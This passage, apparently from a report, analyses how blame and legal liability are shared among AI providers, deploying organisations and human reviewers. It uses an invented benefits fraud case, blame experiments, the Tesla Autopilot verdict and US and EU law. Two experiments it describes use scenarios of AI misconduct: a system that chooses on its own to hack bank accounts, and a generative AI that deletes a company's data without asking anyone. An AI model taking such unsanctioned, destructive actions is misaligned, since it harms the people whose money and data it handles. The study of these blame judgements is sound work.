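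Criteria for meaningful control are mainly useful before a harm occurs. Finding that there was no meaningful control does not show who is to blame. An inquiry must also establish who decided to use the model without that control, and whether that person could have known it was missing. If a manager could have known, the lack of control is a reason to blame the manager.

### Why people blame the human in the team

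Experiments suggest that sharing a task with an AI system can increase the blame a person receives. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues gave 1,801 people online a story about a two-member team processing bank loans. The first member was always human, and the second was either an AI system or another person, depending on the participant. The team had made a mistake, but the story did not show which member had caused it. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two. The table gives the first member's share.

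| Study | Who the first member was | Mistake | Paired with AI | Paired with a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | The participant | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 (602 people) | Someone else | Falsified financial information | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | Someone else | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 (296 people) | The participant | Loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
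| 4 (601 people) | Someone else | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | The participant | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

(The paper's own summary gives the largest difference as 14.2, but the averages in its text imply 13.2.)

People assigned more responsibility to the human paired with AI even when they were that human and had every reason to pass it on. The second study suggests they did so partly because they thought the human had more freedom to act than the AI system did. This belief accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which pairing with AI raised the human's share. Neither a threat to people's self-worth nor their beliefs about whether the AI system had a mind explained the effect.

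Nyilasy and colleagues say that an even split would be rational when there is no evidence against either member. That is doubtful for the AI pairs, because many philosophers would say that an AI system cannot be morally responsible at all. The slider also let participants divide responsibility only between the two members. They could not assign any to the bank or the software maker, so some of the extra points they gave the human may belong to those parties. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and all of the stories concerned bank loans.

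An older driving experiment supports the same conclusion. Awad and colleagues (2020) studied crashes in cars that a human and a machine drove together, and found that people blamed the machine less when both drivers made a mistake. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recount this finding in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, but they also cite a study by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more.

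Participants blamed the AI system more than its user in several of the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by Carro and Lagnado. They read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, then rated the user and the system for blame on separate scales from 0 to 100. The researchers varied which choices the user made and which the system made.

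| Who chose the goal and the method | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| User chose both | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User asked for money, AI system chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI system chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

These results fit those of Nyilasy and colleagues better than they first appear to. In both sets of experiments, people blamed the party that seemed to have chosen freely, and a system that decides by itself to rob people seems to have much more freedom than a loan system that works within a bank's rules. But freedom doesn't fully explain the results, because when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI system, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI system had been for the same act.

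The fraud model in the benefits office is much more like the loan system than the hacker. It only scores claims, so people who hear about the case are likely to blame the caseworker.

### Blame doesn't fall in step with control

Two experiments suggest that people mostly don't blame a reviewer less for having less power over the outcome until the reviewer has hardly any power left.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six actions, and an AI system could grey out some as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from within seven seconds. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before rating their own responsibility.

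People with one available action felt less responsible than the rest. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly. Participants in every group could also reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them would not have saved the drone. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change with the number of actions, so participants with no real choice felt less responsible but did not hold the developer more responsible.

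Faas and colleagues conclude that an organisation could leave reviewers a second option that achieves nothing, just to keep them feeling responsible.

Outside observers show a similar pattern. In the first experiment in *In the loop, out of sync*, 260 people read about a hospital AI system that wrongly classified a patient as low priority, who then died. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, a nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital's board. They rated the nurse almost equally responsible whether the nurse had to authorise each decision or only intervened when necessary, but far less responsible when the system ran without the nurse.

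A second experiment with 520 people varied whether the hospital had met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions. When it had not, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but the nurse no less responsible. This is the best evidence here for Elish's idea, because participants noticed the bad design and blamed the people behind it, yet still blamed the person nearest the harm as much as before. The result also shows why a scale with only two ends, like the one Nyilasy and colleagues used, can mislead. Participants here rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame the board more without blaming the nurse less.

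Both findings need some caution, because finding no significant difference between groups doesn't prove there is none, and the participants were judging a game and a short story. But if the pattern holds, people will judge the benefits caseworker as someone who could have said no, and will give less weight than they should to the target, the hidden date and the written reason.

### Where the AI system's share goes

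In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a system that deleted a company's data. Each judged two of four cases, dividing fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. One juror assigned 65% of the fault to the system for deleting the data without asking anyone, and didn't want to blame the company separately because it had not been directly involved.

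The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again. Three people who had begun with identical answers in the case of a leaked manuscript show how differently this can turn out:

| | Victim | Deploying company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First person, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
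| Second person, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third person, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first person moved the AI system's whole share of the fault to the company. The second raised the other parties' shares a little, keeping them in proportion. The third lowered the company's share and more than doubled the victim's.

How common this "blame leakage" is depends on the standard of comparison. If the company should absorb all of the system's share, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 answers (73%). This standard assumes that the company should answer for its system as an employer answers for an employee, which is a reasonable view but not the only one. If rescaling the shares in proportion is acceptable, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%), and 13 answers increased the victim's share by more than rescaling would.

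People who blamed the AI system didn't seem confused about what it was. Their tendency to see planning or feeling in the AI systems they use every day was at most weakly related to the fault they assigned (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11).

For the benefits case, this means that the finding "the AI was at fault" is incomplete. Readers will shift the system's share of the blame to somebody else, who could well be the caseworker, or the claimant for not reporting a change in earnings.

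### Radiologists before mock jurors

Other experiments concern doctors who disagree with an AI system. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes one in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan that an AI system had correctly flagged. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 74.7% of the mock jurors found a breach of the duty of care. When the radiologist looked once before seeing the flag and again after, 52.9% did. The figure without any AI system was 56.3%, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, but that comparison probably comes from an earlier experiment.

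The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions, but the evidence that the radiologist had formed an independent view was different. This gives reviewers a self-interested reason to want the office to record their unaided judgement, since the record can protect them when they are wrong. The result is only partly reassuring about jurors, however, because a second look shows more effort but also gives the radiologist another chance to catch the bleed.

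Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the five versions of the earlier experiment. One had no AI system, and the other four varied whether the system had found the abnormality and what participants learned about its errors. Participants were more likely to hold radiologists liable for missing an abnormality that the AI system had caught. Telling them how often the system was wrong reduced this effect, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. That makes sense, because ignoring a warning looks much worse to someone who assumes that warnings are always right. Douer and Meyer raised this issue about UBS.

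The same research found more leniency towards radiologists who had *agreed* with an AI system that missed the abnormality. If real courts and employers behave this way, reviewers are safer following the system than overriding it, whatever they think of the case. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says radiologists have strong incentives to go along with the system because others can hold a mistaken disagreement against them later. In radiology this leads to unnecessary scans and anxiety, and in the benefits office, where the system's output is an accusation, it would lead to more wrongful suspensions. Blaming reviewers mainly for overrides could therefore make them less careful, which is what people who oppose clearing reviewers want to prevent.

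### Why the results differ

The radiology experiments suggest that people would judge the caseworker leniently for accepting the wrong flag, while the loan experiments suggest the opposite. Both findings can hold because the experiments make different comparisons. People may think better of someone who agrees with an AI system than of someone who overrides it, and still blame that person more than someone who works with a colleague.

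Other differences between the experiments affect the results. An AI system that chooses its own method attracts more blame than one that only gives advice. Participants can blame a company or a manager only if the question mentions them. If their ratings must add up to 100, they can blame one party more only by blaming another less, a constraint that separate ratings avoid. The experiments also ask about different things, including moral responsibility, causation, legal fault and breach of duty, which participants may not distinguish as carefully as a court would.

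An inquiry therefore cannot use a single number from these studies to correct its findings, for example by subtracting ten points from the caseworker's share of the blame. Also, the participants were members of the public who read short stories on their own, without hearing evidence, questioning witnesses or arguing with each other. A trained investigator may do better. The studies are more useful as a list of the ways a judgement can go wrong.

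### How an inquiry can avoid misplacing blame

The first precaution is to wait before assigning blame. Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, headlines were focused on human error, long before the official reports came out. If the benefits office has to make an early statement, it can say that it wrongly suspended a payment, has restored it and is looking into why, without mentioning what the caseworker did.

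Before judging anybody, the investigator should list everyone who could have prevented the harm, including managers and the provider, and write down what each controlled and knew. The investigator should then rate each party separately before comparing them, to avoid being forced to choose between blaming the caseworker and blaming the model.

The investigator should also trace every fault in the model to the people or organisations behind it. Someone supplied the old record, someone decided that the model didn't need to account for the record's age, and someone set the threshold of 0.80. If the evidence doesn't show who made one of these choices, the investigator should state that in the report, so that readers don't blame the caseworker or the claimant by default.

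A useful test of the draft is to replace the model with a colleague. Suppose a member of the fraud team had put a red note on the file saying "suspected fraud", and the caseworker had confirmed it in 11 seconds. An investigator who would blame the caseworker less in that case needs a reason for the difference. A good reason might be that a caseworker can ask a colleague what the note is based on, and the colleague can answer for the mistake. The claim that a human should have known better than a machine is a reason only if the human had better information.

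To avoid excusing too much, the investigator can apply the opposite test and imagine that the same caseworker had skipped the payslip in an office with no target and a well-designed screen. Any criticism that would still apply concerns the caseworker's own conduct. None of the experiments tested these precautions in real inquiries, but they take little effort.

The wording of the report matters too, because many readers will see only a sentence or two.

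| Wording that misplaces blame | Better wording |
|---|---|
| "The AI wrongly identified the claimant as a fraudster." | "The model flagged the claim because the office had supplied an earnings record last updated 14 months earlier." |
| "A caseworker approved the suspension without checking." | "The caseworker confirmed the flag after 11 seconds without opening the payslip. The screen did not show the age of the earnings record, and 34 of 40 colleagues confirmed the same flag in a test." |
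| "The cause was human error." | "The caseworker did not open the payslip, and managers did not measure how many wrong flags caseworkers confirmed." |

The finding on blame in the invented case might then read:

The caseworker should have opened the payslip, which would have taken about 20 seconds, and deserves some criticism for not doing so. That criticism should be limited because the office had not told caseworkers how often flags were wrong and had made rejecting a flag much slower than confirming one. The managers who set the target and approved the screen had more power to prevent wrongful suspensions. They could have discovered the problem by checking a sample of confirmed flags, but they did not. On the present evidence, they deserve more of the blame than the caseworker. We do not know whether the provider warned the office that the model ignores the age of its records, so we make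 no finding about the provider yet.

The managers deserve to be judged by the same standard as the caseworker. If the government had imposed the target, or the provider had assured the office that wrong flags were extremely rare, the managers would have had less control or knowledge, and the inquiry would have to change its finding to avoid shifting undeserved blame from the caseworker to them.

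## How courts and statutes divide liability

An inquiry can find the managers in the invented benefits office more to blame than the caseworker without settling who must compensate the claimant. A court needs a legal ground for holding each party liable and a rule for deciding from its findings how much each must pay. These rules vary, so two courts that agree on every fact can order very different payments.

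### Negligence

Someone who sues over harm caused by carelessness usually has to prove negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm and was closely enough connected to it, and that they suffered a loss. To decide causation, courts normally start with the counterfactual test, which lawyers call the "but-for" test.

To decide whether there was a breach, American courts often use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. As Htin explains, a party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which:

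*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. In the invented case, opening the payslip takes 20 seconds, which costs about 22 cents if a caseworker's time costs $40 an hour. The earlier figures imply a 2% chance that opening it prevents a wrongful suspension, so it is worthwhile if a wrongful suspension costs an honest claimant more than about $11. The office's failure to display the date of every earnings record is even harder to defend, because displaying it would have cost almost nothing per claim.

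Htin warns that the formula fails when an AI system detects patterns no person can see, because no amount of effort would let a reviewer check its output. This reasoning might excuse a doctor who accepted a system's wrong reading of a scan, but not a caseworker who could have caught the system's error by reading a payslip.

### Turning percentages into payments

In a more serious version of the benefits case, the claimant is evicted and loses $100,000 before the office restores the payment. A jury assigns 60% of the fault to the office as deployer, 30% to the provider and 10% to the reviewer.

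Under comparative fault, the jury can also assign a share of the fault to the claimant. If it assigned 10% to the claimant for not reporting a change in earnings, most US states would reduce the compensation to $90,000. A few states still apply contributory negligence, under which a claimant with any fault receives nothing. Many others bar a claim only when the claimant's fault reaches 50% or 51%.

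States also differ on how much each defendant can owe. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the whole sum from any one defendant. Nguyen and colleagues describe a common compromise, in which only a defendant with a majority of the fault can owe the whole sum. The table applies these rules to the 60/30/10 split, with no fault on the claimant.

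| Rule | Most the deployer can owe | Most the provider can owe | Most the reviewer can owe | What the claimant receives if the provider is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $60,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| Several liability, with the employer answering for the reviewer | $70,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
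| Joint and several liability only from 51% of the fault | $100,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The claimant never receives more than $100,000 in total. A defendant that pays more than its share can usually recover the excess from the others, so the choice of rule matters most when a defendant cannot pay. The claimant, who did nothing wrong, bears that risk under several liability, while the other defendants bear it under joint and several liability. A provider with 30% of the fault might then have to pay a bankrupt deployer's 60% as well.

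Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, because jurors who cannot assign fault to the AI system sometimes move its share to the user or the victim. If the share went to a user with no money, the victim could collect it from another liable party, but if it went to the victim, the victim's compensation would still fall.

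### When an employer answers for its employee

An employer is generally liable for harm that an employee negligently causes in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The office would therefore owe the reviewer's $10,000 as well as its own $60,000. The employer may not be liable if the employee acts for purely personal reasons, such as suspending a neighbour's payment out of spite, and it usually isn't liable for harm caused by independent contractors. An office that hires an outside firm to review its flags may therefore be liable only for its own mistakes.

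It often matters little to the claimant whether the caseworker or the manager was at fault, because the office pays for both. The division can still matter near a threshold such as 51%. If the shares were 45% for the office, 40% for the provider and 15% for the reviewer, the office alone would fall short, but adding the share of the reviewer, its employee, would bring it to 60%.

The reviewer is also personally liable, although claimants seldom sue an employee who has less money than the employer. In 1957 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed an employer to recover damages from its negligent driver. Employers rarely try this, and California generally requires them to cover losses that employees incur by doing their jobs.

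### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla over Autopilot's design and warnings. They argued that Autopilot should not have worked on that kind of road, should have used a camera to check that McGee was watching, and should have braked for obstacles outside the lane. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

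In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee had already settled with the claimants, so he was not a defendant, Marquette University Law School notes. Florida law lets a jury assign fault to someone outside the lawsuit and generally makes each defendant liable only for its own share. The jury valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's 33% came to $19.5 million and $23.1 million respectively, CBT News reports.

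The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to about $243 million. Tesla therefore owed nearly twice the victims' total losses, although it bore a third of the fault.

The most detailed record of what the car detected was a "collision snapshot". Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded it to Tesla's servers moments after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. For years Tesla said it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the claimants' lawyers recovered the computers from the police, and a hacker working with them found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla later said in court that the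 snapshot had been on its servers all along.

The data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, but had still planned a path through the parked SUV. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla argued that a driver watching the road would have had plenty of time to react. The claimants argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. A warning at 170 feet would have given someone searching for a phone less than two seconds to react, so the claimants' other argument, that Autopilot should not have worked there at all, may have been stronger.

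Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to reimburse the claimants for retrieving it. Tesla says the dispute inflamed the jury, and quotes one of the claimants' experts, who told the press that jurors awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. That is only the expert's opinion about the jurors' thinking, though it's plausible that the dispute affected them.

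In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the case was pending in July, when business groups filed the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that the verdict would discourage manufacturers from adding safety features. Tesla's 33% share could also affect the punitive damages. Florida caps these at three times the compensation, and Tesla argues that the cap is three times its own share of that compensation, or about $128 million.

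### When the records are missing

Losing records can have much worse consequences for a defendant than it had for Tesla. A US federal judge may tell the jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, or may decide the case against that party, but only if it meant to keep the records from its opponent.

Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes a lawsuit by the self-driving car company WeRide against a rival, AllRide. AllRide had left on an automatic setting that deleted company emails. It had also deleted employees' email accounts and moved to a messaging app that erased messages. The judge struck out the defences of AllRide and two individuals and entered default against all three, so they lost without a trial on whether they were liable.

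In a lawsuit between Meta and BrandTotal, an automatic process deleted relevant data, and the judge found that BrandTotal had been at least negligent. According to the law firm Sidley, he left the jury to decide whether the loss was intentional and, if so, whether to draw a conclusion from it. BrandTotal also had to pay 75% of Meta's costs for raising the matter.

The benefits office would run the same risk if it kept deleting logs after the claimant had threatened to sue. Deleting them before anyone could foresee a lawsuit usually carries no such penalty. Missing logs often help the defendant, because the claimant normally has to prove the case and may lose if they cannot show what the model received or what the caseworker saw. An office with no separate duty to keep logs therefore has some reason to keep few of them.

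### New rules in Colorado and California

Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189* in May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The bill replaces a 2024 law that never took effect and would have required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the new law drops this duty.

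The fault rule in the new law applies only to claims of unlawful discrimination under state law. If an automated system materially influenced an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan or public benefits, the court must divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. The law creates no new joint and several liability and gives individuals no new right to sue.

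It also voids some indemnity clauses, in which one company promises to cover another's liability. A provider cannot use a contract to make the deployer pay for the provider's part in unlawful discrimination, and a deployer cannot do the reverse. Without this rule, a large provider could undo the court's division of fault through its standard terms. Either company can still buy insurance. A provider can also keep its indemnity if it supplied the required documentation and the deployer used the system in an unintended way.

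California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, covers a wider range of harms. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The office could therefore no longer use "the AI recommended it" as a complete defense, but it could still blame the provider or the caseworker. The rule prevents defendants from shifting fault to a machine that cannot pay damages, and leaves existing law to divide liability among people and companies.

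### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not negligent. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

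Two articles of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive make it easier for claimants to prove that a product was defective and caused their damage. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

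A further presumption helps claimants who face excessive difficulty proving their case because the technology is complex. The claimant must also show that the defect or the causal link is likely, although Htin's summary suggests that complexity alone is enough. A benefits claimant might meet this condition by showing that the model used old records without checking their dates, but would not meet it by knowing only that a complicated model exists.

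The directive is stricter about missing logs than US federal courts are, because its presumption of defect for undisclosed evidence doesn't depend on intent. Nobody can disclose a log that never existed, but the directive's preamble says that a court should also presume a defect when a product lacks logging functions the law requires. For most AI systems, this second presumption will matter only once the AI Act's logging duties begin.

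Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. If a defective medical AI system misleads a doctor who should have noticed the error, the patient can claim the full loss from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. Claims against deployers still fall mostly under national negligence law. The European Commission proposed rules to make those claims easier too, but withdrew them in 2025.

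### When a human decision counts as automated

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows exceptions for consent, some contracts, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Because the rule covers only solely automated decisions, a deployer might hope to avoid it by having an employee click "confirm".

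The Court of Justice limited this option in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions. The German court hearing the case reported that banks almost always refused a consumer loan to applicants with a low score. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

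The reasoning is that treating only the bank as the decision-maker would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but would have had no duty to explain.

The court did not say how often a person must depart from a score to avoid this result. A percentage would be a poor test, because even a perfect reviewer would confirm 96% of the invented office's flags. Its 25% catch rate and 11-second confirmation are much better evidence that the office draws strongly on the model.

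The SCHUFA judgment determines who has duties under the GDPR but doesn't address how to divide a loss. Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by breaches of the regulation. If several organisations are responsible for the same damage, each is liable to the person for the full amount, and one that pays it can recover the others' shares from them.

### When nobody can prove the cause

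Dividing fault becomes much harder if a court cannot establish what caused the harm. The British asbestos cases concern mesothelioma, a cancer that can appear decades after someone breathes in asbestos. Many victims had worked for several negligent employers, and doctors could not determine whose asbestos had caused the disease. Every employer would therefore have escaped liability under the but-for test.

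In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords held that an employer was liable if it had materially increased a worker's risk of disease. In *Barker* (2006), it held that each employer owed only a share of the damages matching its contribution to the risk. Within three months, Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma, so that victims could again recover full damages from any one liable employer. Proportional liability survives for some other diseases. In *Heneghan* (2016), the Court of Appeal applied it to the lung cancer death of a man exposed to asbestos at work. Six employers were together responsible for about 35% of his exposure, and each owed damages only in proportion to its own contribution.

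The benefits figures show why someone might want to extend proportional liability to joint decisions. Suppose the provider carelessly designed a red warning that makes weak flags look certain, and all 300 wrongly suspended claimants sue. The office's data put the probability that seeing the flag changed the outcome at between 47% and 80%. If the court accepts 47%, every claim against the provider fails, although the warning caused about 140 of the suspensions. If the court accepts 51%, all 300 claimants recover their full losses, although about 147 of them would have lost their payments anyway. With proportional liability at 47%, the provider would pay 47% of each loss, and if the losses were equal, its total bill would match the harm it did.

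Individual awards would still be wrong, because about 140 people would receive less than half of what the provider owed them and 160 would receive money for harm it had not caused. English judges have also kept the exception narrow. In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann required the possible causes to work in the same way, as asbestos from different employers does, but a misleading screen and a rushed caseworker work in different ways. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient whose chance of survival had fallen from 42% to 25% after a late diagnosis.

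The strongest reason for caution about proportional liability is that better records can often show what a reviewer saw and thought, whereas they could not have shown which employer's asbestos caused a cancer. If an office could limit its liability to 47% by never recording unaided judgements, it would have less reason to record them. Proportional liability seems fairer when the cause is unclear despite good records. If it is unclear because the defendant failed to keep records it should have kept, a presumption against that defendant makes more sense.

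### The benefits case in Colorado and the EU

If the invented office were in Colorado, the claimant would probably get little help from the new law. It covers public benefits but excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", which may describe the fraud model. The law also requires a deployer to be a "person doing business in Colorado", and it is unclear whether a public office counts as one.

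If the law does apply, the claimant would still need to show discrimination, for example that earnings records are out of date more often for workers of one national origin. The court would then divide fault between the developer (the provider) and the deployer (the office). The law gives the caseworker no separate share, so on the most natural reading the office's share would be its own 60% plus the caseworker's 10%. Of a $100,000 loss, the office would owe $70,000 and the provider $30,000. The provider would owe nothing under this rule if it had sold the model only for choosing which claims to audit and the office had used it to suspend payments.

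The law also defines "meaningful human review". The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output, so confirming a decision in 11 seconds without opening the payslip wouldn't qualify. But claimants can request this review only after a bad outcome, and the law doesn't require it for the original decision.

In the EU, the claimant's easiest case would be against the office. The Product Liability Directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses such as a missed payment. If the suspension caused diagnosed depression, the claimant could sue the provider for that harm, and the caseworker's mistake would not reduce the provider's liability. The claimant would still have to show the model was defective, which would be difficult if the office supplied the old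 record with a new date.

The GDPR covers financial losses as well as distress. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the office may have made an automated decision despite the click, and would then need a law that authorised the decision and provided safeguards. The claimant could also argue more simply that the office breached the GDPR's requirement to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, because it used an earnings record that was 14 months old. That argument doesn't depend on how carefully the caseworker reviewed the flag. To escape liability, the office would have to prove that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage, which would be very hard because it chose the data, the threshold and the hourly target.
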